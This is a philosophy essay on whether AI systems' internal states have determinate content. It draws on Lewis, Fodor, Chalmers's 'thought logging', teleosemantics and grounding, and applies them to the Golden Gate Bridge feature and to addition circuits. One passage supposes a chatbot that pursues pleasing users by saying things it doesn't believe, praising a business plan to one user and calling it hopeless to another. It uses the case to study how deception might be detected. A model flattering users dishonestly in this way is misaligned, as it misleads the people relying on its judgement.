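Principles like these distinguish the boxes. The adding box has a state that occurs when the units add up to ten or more and that increases the tens by one, as a carried ten should. Nothing in the lookup box has this role. Both boxes' answers fit the hypothesis that the box is carrying a ten, but the internal facts now rule it out for the lookup box.

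There may be no clear answer about which kind a system belongs to, and Lewis accepted that this could leave its attitudes indeterminate. The 58C is an easy case because its maker produced many copies of one design. For a chatbot, the kind might be all copies with the same weights, or it might include earlier and later versions in which similar states play different roles.

### When the internal facts run out

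Complete knowledge of the adding box still leaves some rival interpretations. Suppose that each number in it stands for twice what we normally take it to stand for, so that "57" stands for 114. Then "68 + 57 = 125" means that 136 plus 114 is 250, which is also true. The stored 1 stands for twenty instead of ten. Since

2*x* + 2*y* = 2(*x* + *y*),

every step inside the box is just as correct as before.

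In 1974, Lewis accepted two kinds of indeterminacy. The meanings of whole sentences may not settle the meanings of their parts. And if no interpretation fits a person perfectly, several imperfect ones may be equally good, as might happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ on what the person believes or wants. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, Lewis would conclude "that we have not yet found all the constraints".

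In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis adds another constraint on interpretation. Some properties, such as having a certain mass or charge, mark real similarities between things, and Lewis calls these natural. Others group things arbitrarily. For example, something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Lewis holds that, other things being equal, an interpretation on which a word means blue is better than one on which it means grue.

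Naturalness also makes some objects better candidates for reference than others. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped portion of matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical composition change abruptly at Bruce's edges, but nothing marks the edges of the other portion. Naturalness comes in degrees, and an interpreter has to balance it against the other constraints.

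This might help with the boxes. Suppose the adding box also has a key for multiplying, and gives 3,876 for 68 × 57. If every number stands for its double, the box has taken 136 and 114 and given 7,752, which is half their product. Someone could save the doubled interpretation by saying that "×" means multiplying and then halving. This illustrates Lewis's warning that one perverse assignment of content can compensate for another. But multiplying is a more natural operation than multiplying and then halving, so naturalness favours the usual interpretation. Naturalness helps less with a box that only adds, because 114 is just as natural a number as 57.

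### Is naturalness a principled constraint?

Lewis didn't invent natural properties to solve this problem. In the same paper he uses them to explain what makes a regularity a law of nature, and to avoid counting extra causes. When butter melts in a hot pan, the cause is the rapid motion of the pan's molecules. The pan also has the property of containing whatever phenomenon plays the role of heat in our world, but Lewis excludes this as a second cause because it is too unnatural.

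However, a distinction can be useful in explaining laws and causes without having anything to do with what people mean. Lewis's argument for connecting the two begins with the claim that our language has a fairly determinate interpretation, which he regards as more certain than any philosophical argument against it. Putnam's permutations show that some familiar constraints aren't enough to make the interpretation determinate, so there must be another constraint, and naturalness would be enough. The argument is reasonable if one already believes that meaning is determinate, much as astronomers may infer an unseen planet from the way the others move. But a sceptic who denies that meaning is determinate has no reason to accept it. The argument also supports only the existence of some further constraint, which might not be naturalness.

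Lewis also suggests a better justification for the constraint, based on the principle of charity, which is that we should interpret people as having reasonable beliefs. Someone who has seen a thousand green emeralds has good reason to expect the next one to be green, and no good reason to expect it to be grue. On this view, naturalness matters because it is part of what makes someone's expectations reasonable. This seems principled for human beings, because we already assume that they all learn from experience in roughly the same way. It is less secure for a network, which may pick up on patterns that no person would. Researchers would need evidence about how the network generalises before assuming that its states stand for the properties we find natural.

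*No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) looks for versions of several of Lewis's theories, including his account of reference, that don't assume the world itself makes some properties perfectly natural. If some properties still make better meanings than others, something else has to explain why. Our scientific interests might, for example, but then one could ask why they should determine what a machine's states are about.

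### Starting from internal representations

Jerry Fodor instead took internal states as basic. According to his view, representationalism, to believe something is to have an internal representation that has that content and plays the right causal role. Behaviour results from beliefs and so is evidence for them, but it doesn't make them what they are.

On this view, two interpretations can fit everything a system does whether or not its internal states are indeterminate. The behaviour doesn't settle what those states represent, just as an observer can't tell from the answers on the display whether there is a stored ten. The adding box has a state that could represent ten and the lookup box doesn't, however an observer interprets their answers.

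But representationalists can't rely on interpretation to give internal states their content, so they need some other account of why the stored 1 stands for ten and not twenty. Fodor appealed to causal relations between representations and things in the world, and others to the information a state carries or to its function. If no such account worked, internal states would have no determinate content either. Under representationalism, then, sceptics can't extend their doubts from behaviour to internal states, but they can still challenge the content of internal states directly.

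### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers distinguishes three versions of radical interpretation. Davidson's starts from behaviour and Lewis's from physical facts. Chalmers adds computational interpretation, which starts from the algorithm a system is running and the states it is in. For a neural network, this means its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. The two boxes behave alike but differ computationally. Two adding boxes that ran the same program on different chips would differ only physically.

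Lewis said that interpreting Karl wasn't a real-life task, since nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers points out that we can come much closer to knowing all such facts about an AI system. He proposes "thought logging", in which a separate system would take a description of what the AI is computing and produce a running list of its propositional attitudes.

Chalmers gives the example of a log of a chess program's attitudes. It records that the program has the goal of winning, judges with 80 per cent confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers would therefore log only the active or most important attitudes. He would also like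 to record the system's reasons for them and the mechanisms responsible.

Current methods are a long way from this. For one of the closest that Chalmers discusses, Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to detect people's names in a network's activations and another to detect countries. They used a third to identify which country the network had linked to each name. From a text about several people, the probes could produce a list of statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for kinds of statement that the researchers chose in advance. It is also unclear how to extend probes to goals, because training a probe requires examples for which the right answer is known, and nobody has an independent list of a model's goals.

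Another difficulty is that content may depend on a system's surroundings. Lewis imagines Fred and Ted, who are alike inside and have each heard of a pretty town named Castlemaine. Fred's town is in Australia, and Ted's is at the opposite end of the earth. In one sense they believe different things, but Lewis was interested in the content their beliefs share, which explains their behaviour. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on intentionality*, calls Lewis's approach the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows. Chalmers suggests that a log could use this sort of shared content where facts about the environment are missing. For example, it might contain "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

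### Would there be one correct log?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a talk at a 2026 conference, argues that there may be no unique list of attitudes for Chalmers's log to record. According to interpretationism, a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, but several incompatible lists may be equally good. The log's contents would then depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or defend stricter constraints on interpretation, such as ideal rationality.

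It traces the problem to Quine and Davidson, whose arguments were about behaviour. It says that an interpretation must also make sense of a system's internal organisation, but gives no example of two interpretations that do this equally well. We can't assume that interpretations which fit the behaviour equally well will always fit the internal facts equally well too. For example, the hypothesis that the box is carrying a ten fitted both boxes until we considered what was inside them.

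Some interpretations still fit equally well when internal facts are included, so the objection doesn't depend on ignoring those facts. We could log the adding box as having stored a ten or a twenty, and nothing inside the box would make either entry the correct one. Fewer interpretations would fit a larger system that also multiplies, counts objects and talks about them, but this doesn't prove that only one would.

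Ties between interpretations may not matter much. In his postscripts, Lewis suggests that when several interpretations are equally good, we could attribute to Karl only the attitudes common to all of them. A log that followed this rule would be shorter, but its contents would be unique. Suppose two interpretations of the chess program differ over whether it is thinking of whole chess pieces or of their present stages, as in Quine's rabbit example. They could still be the same on which move it is going to make and what would count as winning. This looks like the harmless kind of indeterminacy that Davidson had in mind.

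It would be much more serious if the program was trying to win on one of the best interpretations and trying to lose on another. The abstract doesn't show that this can happen once all the internal facts are taken into account. Lewis didn't rule it out either, because he only expressed confidence that a further constraint would be found.

Chalmers can also reject interpretationism, as the abstract suggests. He says that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave many indeterminacies, and that philosophers increasingly combine them with theories based on the information those states carry. Whether there is one correct log then depends on whether some such theory can give the states determinate content.

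### Two verdicts on language models

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs and desires, and compare what interpretationists and representationalists should say. They think there is strong evidence that models have internal representations of the world. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act.

According to interpretationism, a system's beliefs and desires depend on what it does. One worry is that a chatbot can do little except write. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They add that coding agents now break a task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails, and that beliefs and goals naturally explain this behaviour. However, users set these agents' goals, and the agents often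 begin each session with no memory of the last. Their behaviour may also reflect a patchwork of influences from training, instructions and prompts rather than a unified set of desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. Perhaps no interpretation fits such behaviour well, whereas several fit perfectly in the problem of the two boxes. Instability could still lead to indeterminacy, because there may be several equally good compromises, as Lewis said of the compulsive thief.

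They suggest two replies to the problem of instability. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that the one playing chess today has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. Or the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying things it doesn't believe.

They conclude that representationalists have an easier task, because researchers have limited evidence about how models behave but complete access to their internal workings. But they don't claim that representationalism already shows that models have beliefs. An internal representation has to guide behaviour in the right way to count as a belief, and it may not do so if its effects change with every prompt. Researchers can also read every activation without knowing what any of them represents.

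The choice between the two views matters when a model may be saying things it doesn't believe. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that his business plan is excellent and another that the same plan is hopeless. A representationalist could look for an internal state that represents the plan's prospects and stays the same in both conversations. If that state had the right content and role, it would show what the model believed, even if the answers also fitted other explanations. An interpretationist who considers only behaviour could use the discovery to predict what the model will say next. But if the model's actual and possible behaviour fitted two accounts of its beliefs equally well, the discovery couldn't make one of them correct.

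## Can a theory of representation fix what an internal state is about?

Someone who takes internal states as basic still has to explain how they get their content. Philosophers have proposed that a state's content depends on what it correlates with, what evolution or learning selected it to do, what role it has in the system, or which part of the world it matches in structure. They developed these accounts for people and animals, and none fully determines what a state is about.

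### One feature, four answers

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a convenient test case. Suppose it is a real part of the network's workings and is active on text about the bridge. It might represent

1. the bridge itself,
2. text about the bridge, whatever words the text uses,
3. certain strings, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and its translations, or
4. what tends to come next, such as the words "fog" and "San Francisco".

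These answers differ on when the feature is mistaken. When it is active on a review of a band called Golden Gate Bridge, it is correct if it represents the string but mistaken if it represents the topic. When a poem describes the bridge without naming it and then turns to the poet's divorce, the feature is correct if it represents the topic but mistaken if it represents what comes next.

The first two answers are harder to separate. A library catalogue card with the subject heading "Golden Gate Bridge" is about a book, because the card is wrong if the book is on another subject. But the card is also about the bridge, because the bridge is the subject it lists for the book. The feature could similarly mark a passage as about the bridge, and so represent both the passage and the bridge.

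If a theory doesn't settle which answer is right, the feature may have vague content or no content at all. Nobody can say which stone is the last one that belongs to Ben Nevis, but the mountain exists and is in Scotland. The feature's content may be vague in the same way, with nothing to decide between several close candidates. To show that the feature has no content, a sceptic would have to show that absurd answers, such as Tower Bridge or the number 12, fit just as well, or that nothing would count as a mistake.

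### Correlation and the disjunction problem

On the simplest account, a state is about whatever it carries information about. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) is the classic source. Dretske required the state to guarantee that the thing is present, but on looser versions the state only has to make it more likely that the thing is present.

This account makes mistakes impossible. Suppose the feature is also active on descriptions of Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge, another red suspension bridge. Its activity then carries the information that the text is about one of the two bridges, so on this account that is what it represents, and its response to the Lisbon text is correct. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because anything else that activates a state is added to its content after an "or". Boghossian's example of a cow on a dark night raises the same problem.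 A state with content must be capable of being wrong, so the problem supports the stronger conclusion that if content were only correlation, no state would have any.

Dretske suggested that a state's content comes from what it correlated with while the system was learning, so later responses to other things can be mistakes. This theory fits a network better than a person, because a network's training has a definite end. Fodor objected that the system would have responded to those other things during learning too, if it had encountered them. The model's training text probably included descriptions of Lisbon's bridge, and if these activated the feature, then on Dretske's theory its content includes them.

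Correlation also fails to choose between the four answers, since the feature carries information about all of them. Mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures how much knowing *X* reduces one's uncertainty about *Y*. Once training is over, the bridge can affect the feature only through the text that the model receives, and for any chain of this kind

*I*(bridge; feature) ≤ *I*(text; feature).

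Some information about the bridge may be lost before it reaches the page, and the network can't recover it from the page. If a state represents whatever it carries the most information about, it always represents its nearest cause, here the strings of text. If carrying some information about a thing is enough to represent it, the state represents everything along the causal chain, including the writer's opinions of the bridge.

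### Which links depend on which

Fodor proposed his own solution, which he called asymmetric dependence, in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and developed it in later work. On this account, a thought means *horse*, and not *horse or cow in the dark*, if cows cause it only because horses do. Cows would stop causing the thought if horses did, but if only cows stopped causing it, perhaps because the thinker carried a torch, horses would still cause it.

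On this theory, the feature's response to text about Lisbon's bridge is a mistake, which is a sensible result. The feature responds only because the text resembles text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Further training could remove the response to Lisbon's bridge and leave the response to the Golden Gate Bridge intact, but not the reverse.

The theory gives a less welcome result for the bridge itself. The bridge affects the feature only through text, so if text stopped activating the feature, the bridge would no longer affect it. But if the bridge had never existed and an enormous hoax had produced the same writing, a model trained on that writing would still have the same feature, and the same text would activate it. The bridge's link to the feature therefore depends on the text's link, but not the reverse, which favours answer 2 or 3.

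Fodor faced a similar worry about thoughts of horses, since horses affect those thoughts only through light on the retina. He replied that horses produce endlessly many patterns of light, which have nothing in common except their connection with horses, so no one pattern could be what the thought is about. The bridge feature responds to several languages and to pictures, so a similar reply counts against answer 3. It is less effective against answers 2 and 4, because these inputs have two other things in common: they are all about the bridge, and similar words tend to follow them.

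Fodor's account also can't separate the bridge from its undetached parts, since nothing could break the state's link to one without breaking its link to the other. This is Quine's problem again, though the remaining candidates are all close to each other. Some critics raise the more basic objection that Fodor doesn't explain why one link depends on another. If cows cause horse-thoughts because people *take them for horses*, the explanation relies on the content it was supposed to explain.

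### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks its tongue at small dark things that move. In a pond these are mostly flies, but in a laboratory the frog also snaps at pellets. Teleosemantic theories use selected function to explain when such a response is a mistake. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, which is why hearts still exist. On the mainstream view that Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt, a state represents something if it carries information about it, evolution or learning selected the state for carrying that information, and the system uses the state accordingly. A state can therefore fail at its function, even most of the time, and still represent the same thing. If an animal runs from every rustle, its alarm represents predators even though there is usually no predator there.

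But it is unclear what evolution selected the frog's state for. Ruth Millikan argues that the state represents frog food, because the frog benefits from snapping only if the thing is food. On her view, the state is wrong about the pellet. Karen Neander argues that it represents small dark moving things, because those are what the frog's detector responds to, so the state is right about the pellet. Fodor objected that natural selection can't decide between these answers, because the small dark moving things where frogs evolved were generally food.

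This is a good reason to think that the content of the frog's representation is vague, but not that it has no content. All the candidates describe the same thing in front of the frog, and no theory implies that the frog represents the moon. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about determinacy misguided, because they regard theories of representation as scientific explanations. A biologist can explain why a frog goes hungry among pellets without choosing between "fly" and "food". But this argument is more convincing for the frog than for the bridge feature, whose candidate contents include a steel bridge and the word "fog".

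The first stage of a language model's training, called pre-training, reduces the average value of

−log *p*(next token | text so far),

which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The bridge feature presumably developed because it helped with this. If we ask Millikan's question, the answer is what tends to come next, because a prediction succeeds when the right words follow, whether or not there is a bridge. If we ask Neander's, the answer is text about the bridge or certain strings, because text is what the network responds to. The function could involve the bridge itself only if something in the training depended on the bridge.

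Another option is to ignore history. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity of the whole that we want to explain. If tourists ask a chatbot for directions, the feature helps it send them to the right place, so perhaps it represents the bridge. If a linguist uses an identical model to measure how probable sentences are, perhaps the feature represents what tends to come next. But then its content depends on what people are using the model for, which is awkward for a researcher who looked inside hoping to find content that didn't depend on anyone's interests.

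### Role and structure

Sellars explained the meaning of a word by its role, and one can explain what an internal state is about in the same way. The bridge feature is active when a text mentions orange towers above a strait, and it makes the model more likely to write "suspension bridge" or "1937". This role is much like that of the name "Golden Gate Bridge" in conversation, which favours answer 1.

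In a model that handles only text, however, the feature's role consists entirely of links to text and to other internal states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that writes the same sentences as English speakers but means something very different by them. A model trained on that community's writing would have a feature with exactly the same role. If that role alone determined content, very different interpretations would fit equally well. This supports the conclusion that the feature has no determinate content, rather than slightly vague content. Someone who thinks that role determines content therefore has to include links to things outside the text. They also have to say which links matter, because if all of them did, a model that had never learned when the bridge opened couldn't have a feature with the same content.

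Another approach compares representations to maps. A map of San Francisco represents the city partly because the distances between the marks match the distances between the places. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite experiments from 2021 and 2022 in which the relations between a model's vectors for colour words partly matched the relations between the colours.

Any given structure matches far too many things. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members can be given relations that fit any chosen structure. Suppose that the distances between a model's features for the Golden Gate Bridge, the Bay Bridge and Alcatraz match the distances between the places. They also match the distances between three pubs in Dublin spaced in the same proportions. If matching alone determined what the features were about, they would be no more about San Francisco than about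 the pubs, so this problem also supports the stronger conclusion.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content*, agrees that a match alone isn't enough, but argues that it could give a model's states content about the world if the model exploits the match in a way that explains its success at a task. For example, a model might compare the positions of two features and correctly answer that the Golden Gate Bridge is west of the Bay Bridge. The locations of the bridges, not those of the pubs, would help explain that success.

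Williams sees a difficulty here, because a model that only takes in and produces text doesn't seem to perform the right sort of task. The match with San Francisco explains the model's success if its task is to give a true answer about which bridge is further west, but if the task is to continue the text as people would, a match with patterns in their writing explains it just as well.

| Account | What the bridge feature represents | What the account leaves open | Conclusion if nothing else settles it |
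|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | All four, or just the strings if the strongest correlation wins | What would count as a mistake | No content |
| **Asymmetric dependence** | Probably text about the bridge | Whether it is instead the likely next words | Vague content |
| **Selected function** | After pre-training, text or the likely next words | Exactly what training selected the feature for | Vague content |
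| **Role** | The bridge, if links outside the text count | Any interpretation that preserves the role, if they don't | No content |
| **Structure** | The bridge, if it helps to explain success at the task | Anything with the same structure, if a match is enough | No content |

### Can training connect a vector to a bridge?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things the words are about. He called the corresponding difficulty for computers the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for language models the vector grounding problem. The question is whether a model's vectors are about anything beyond text, independently of how people interpret them.

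Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine two castaways on neighbouring islands who talk by telegraph. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. It has never seen a coconut, so its signals for "coconut" seem to mean nothing beyond what the castaways read into them.

People who discuss such cases use "grounding" for at least five things, which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish.

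| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| **Referential** | A representation with a thing in the world |
| **Sensorimotor** | A concept with representations of sights, sounds and movements |
| **Relational** | A word with other words |
| **Communicative** | Two speakers' ways of using a word |
| **Epistemic** | A word with entries in a store of facts |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Connecting "dog" to an image, to the word "pet" or to a database entry leaves open what that image, word or entry is about. Speakers who agree on how to use "dog" also rely on their words being about something.

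They use another imaginary case to show why cameras alone don't help. Suppose people wore devices that recorded everything they saw, heard and did, and a model learned to predict the next stretch of the recordings. Its representation of a football would be richly connected to the sight of a ball and the movement of kicking. But the model would still only be predicting data from other people's dealings with the world, as a language model does. So the bridge feature's response to photographs may show that the feature isn't tied to particular words, but the network could still be representing patterns in pictures and text rather than the bridge itself.

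Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can meet the two conditions that matter, information and selection. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. The connection is indirect, but most people are also only indirectly connected to enriched uranium and can still think about it.

The case for selection depends on what happens after pre-training. Raters compare a chatbot's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Raters look partly for factual accuracy, so if a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, they should prefer the correct answer, "1937". Internal states that help the model give true answers then persist because they carry information about the bridge, and not just about text. This favours answer 1, though it assumes that the training had some effect on this feature.

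Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that pre-training may sometimes be enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can sometimes predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. Similarly, natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, but animals came to represent food and predators because this helped them survive and reproduce. Their best example is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from transcripts and came to keep track of the position. They expect this to happen only in limited domains. Othello is also an unusually easy case, because the moves in the transcript determine the position, whereas everyone who wrote about the bridge could be wrong about its colour.

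*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) denies that any of this shows that models represent the world. It argues that features in a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training shifts them towards representing human beliefs. Suppose most raters think the Golden Gate Bridge is named after its colour, when it is actually named after the strait it crosses. They will prefer the false answer, so training will favour states that carry information about what raters believe. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* also holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

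A model's internal states can be connected to the world through raters' beliefs. Raters believe that the bridge opened in 1937 because it did, so the date helps to explain which states survived. Similarly, a child whose teacher sometimes makes mistakes still learns about bridges rather than about the teacher's opinions. But the objection about raters does show that the states' selected function could be to track accepted answers rather than true ones, and we can't tell which from cases where raters are right. This would matter to anyone who hoped to use the states to find out what a model takes to be true. It doesn't show that the states have no content, because a state that represents what people believe about the bridge still has content, and that content has something to do with the bridge.

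Some newer systems don't depend on raters in this way. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots and learn partly from records of movements and their results. If a robot's gripper closes on empty air, it has failed to pick up the cup, whatever anyone believes. These robot models are a better case for content about the world, but that content is about objects such as cups, and the case doesn't extend to a feature that developed from text.

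One reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented on the summary that engineers also adjust the internal states of simple controllers until they guide successful behaviour. An oven's temperature control would then seem to have content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that, because they don't think having content requires understanding or a mind, but it would make their conclusion less exciting than it sounds.

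*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have abilities that matter in the world, including understanding, without having states that are about the world. A chatbot could therefore give a tourist good directions to the bridge even if its states represented only what people say about the bridge.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also denies that models represent the world directly. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate pieces of language, which its makers construct. But he is asking what the model as a whole represents. A climate model represents the atmosphere, but one of its variables may stand for the price of coal. Similarly, a model of appropriate language could contain a state that represents a bridge.

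### Harding's three conditions

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets out three conditions that researchers would have to establish before they could say that part of a network represents a property.

1. **Information:** the part's activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
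3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations could get the property wrong.

Researchers can test for information with a probe. They can test for use by removing the information and seeing whether the network does worse. To test for misrepresentation, they can change the activations to indicate the wrong property and see whether the network makes the expected mistakes.

The bridge feature does fairly well, because it carries the information and turning it up changed what the model wrote. But researchers turned it up far beyond its normal maximum. A smaller change that made the model mistake a passage about Lisbon's bridge for one about San Francisco's would be better evidence that the feature can misrepresent.

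Meeting these conditions would distinguish the feature from tree rings, which carry information about rainfall that the tree doesn't use. But it wouldn't always settle what the feature represents. If every passage about the bridge also makes "San Francisco" a likely next phrase, the feature may meet all three conditions for both properties. Researchers can separate some of the candidates by writing unusual texts, such as the band review and the poem about the bridge and the divorce. But no choice of text will separate the bridge itself from text about it, because the model encounters the bridge only through text. The second condition also refers to the network's task, so, as with Williams's account, we have to ask whether that task is to tell the truth or to continue the text. If a feature passes Harding's tests, it is reasonable to conclude that it has content, even if that content is indeterminate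 among a few related candidates.

### Content with no human counterpart

All four answers describe the feature in ordinary English. Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that the contents of an AI system may have no counterpart in any human language. Suppose people in some town are dying younger than before, and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else. It identifies a crucial factor and picks out some instances of it: several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet. It might also cut across every category people have, so that they wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

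In this case we would at least know that the system was sorting things into kinds. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that makes maps and keeps improving its methods, until it uses unfamiliar geometries and mixes spatial with political relations. Its maps might contain nothing that works like a name or a description. Even a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" may be using English words to express alien content.

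Followers of Quine and Davidson may object that an interpreter can always produce some translation. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently and still have no category that matched its own. They add that radical interpretation works by finding beliefs, desires or rational actions, which an AI system may not have.

Alien content is still content, and it can be precise. Suppose that the bridge feature also responds to text about foggy harbours and to film scenes in which a famous city is destroyed. Researchers would probably call these responses errors, but all of the feature's responses might belong to a single category that is useful for predicting text and that nobody has needed a word for. Every response would then be correct, and the feature's content could be determinate even though none of the four answers would state it.

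This possibility brings back the disjunction problem, because someone could explain away any mistake by saying that the feature represents an alien category that includes the misclassified case. A theory of content therefore has to define what counts as success for the system without assuming that it sorts things as people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière take alien content seriously for much the same reason they think models have content at all. If training gives states their content, training unlike anything in human life may give them contents unlike ours, even though people wrote the training text.

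Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with alien content. The first is to find something of ours that serves roughly the same purpose. "Ouch!" expresses pain without describing it, and "I am in pain" describes it, but for most purposes we can use one to report the other. The second is to adopt the alien content ourselves. We could introduce the word "gloobish" to mean whatever makes the system's red light flash. Or we could let the system determine which property "gloobish" stands for without making the system part of the word's meaning. Similarly, a person can use a doctor's word for a disease without meaning "whatever my doctor calls by that name".

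The label "Golden Gate Bridge" may be a case of the first kind. It predicts which texts will activate the feature and what the model will write when someone turns the feature up, so it is useful even if it isn't an exact translation. It is likely to mislead only on texts that the network classifies differently from people.

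## Does looking inside a network settle which rule it follows?

Kripke's sceptic lets Jones cite any fact about her brain, but she doesn't know any that would help. Researchers who study a network that adds are in a better position, because they can follow the whole calculation. It seems they could check whether it adds or quadds.

### Kripke's adding machine

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke considers the idea that Jones means addition because she works like an adding machine. He points out that "machine" can refer either to a program or to a physical device.

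A program is a set of instructions, and instructions need interpreting. If one line tells the machine to add the digits in the units column, the sceptic will ask whether "add" means quadd.

A physical device works without anyone interpreting it, but it is finite. A calculator with room for eight digits gives the right sum whenever the numbers fit, but so would one built to compute a function that matches addition up to that size and gives 5 for anything larger. People ignore the second function because they know the designer wanted addition. Kripke replies that the sceptic can doubt what the designer meant, just as he doubts what a person means by "plus".

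If a gear slips and a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, we call that a malfunction because the designer wanted it to show the sum. If the designer had intended the gear to slip, the same calculator would be working correctly.

The two objections about physical devices are the same as the finitude and error problems for dispositionalism. The objection about programs applies less directly to a network, because its weights aren't instructions in a language and act on the activations whether or not anyone understands them. But once a researcher claims that the weights carry out a certain algorithm, we can ask whether another algorithm describes them just as well.

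### Circles that add

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did modular addition after it had stopped relying on memorised answers. The network added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so 68 + 57 comes to 12. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network was trained on 30 per cent of them.

The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the network does by means of the identity

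cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

and its counterpart for sines. It gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

which is highest when *c* is the right answer. Some wrong answers score nearly as well on any one circle, so the network adds up the scores from five circles with different values of *k*. Only the right answer does well on all five.

In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks that learn sums of this kind don't all use the same method. Some use the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles. Others use the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All the pairs with a given sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the line identifies the sum. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is near the centre and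 that circle gives little information about the sum, but the network can use its other circles. Small changes to a network's design could determine which method it learned, and some networks used both in parallel.

"Which rule does the network follow?" can therefore mean "Which function does it compute?" or "Which method does it use to compute that function?" Kripke's sceptic asks the first question about Jones. The Clock and the Pizza are methods that give the same answers, so we can tell them apart only by looking inside the network.

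Large language models also put numbers on circles. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported this for the model GPT-J in 2025. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes an "addition module" in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Each circle in the module keeps track of a number's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100, and the module adds on all the circles at once. On that scheme, 68 + 57 would come out like this:

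| Remainder after dividing by | 68 | 57 | Their sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **5** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **10** | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| **100** | 68 | 57 | 25 |

Goodfire suspects that the largest circle is imprecise, so the smaller ones may be useful even though the largest already distinguishes every number below 100. On the largest circle, 17 is very close to 16 and 18, but on the circle for 2 it is on the opposite side from both.

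The model uses the same module for other tasks. When asked which month comes six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. A model that stepped round a circle of twelve months would give the same answer, so again only looking inside could reveal the difference. When Goodfire's researchers changed the module's output, the month in the model's answer changed with it. But they had to make the circles many times stronger than they naturally are, and they call their account compelling but incomplete.

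### What the circuits rule out

A network that computed quaddition would need something inside it that made a difference once a number reached the threshold. The circuit that Nanda and colleagues describe has no such component, since it treats every pair of numbers in the same way. Trying all 12,769 sums would also have shown that this network doesn't compute quaddition. For a larger network, inspection can rule out an exception that nobody has yet triggered, which testing can't do. But researchers would have to account for the whole network, not only the part that adds, because a model with a working addition module might also contain something that overrides it when a certain number appears.

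So the sceptic can't claim that the record of such a network gives no information about untried cases, as he does with Jones's past sums. This is progress, but only for cases the network can handle.

The circles for 2, 5, 10 and 100 all return to their starting points after 100 steps. If these are the only circles, they can't distinguish 125 from 25, and something else in the model has to supply the hundreds. The module's function could then be either ordinary addition limited to sums up to 99 or addition on a clock with 100 hours, since the two give the same answers for sums below 100. The way the circles work favours the second description, which may well be right about the module, but nobody would conclude that the model means clock addition by "plus".

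Numbers too long for the whole model raise the same question, and the circles help less with it than column addition would. Jared Warren's defence of dispositionalism could rely on the one simple step that column addition repeats, but the circles involve no such step. To handle longer numbers, the model would need more circles or another method, and the existing circuit doesn't determine which it would use.

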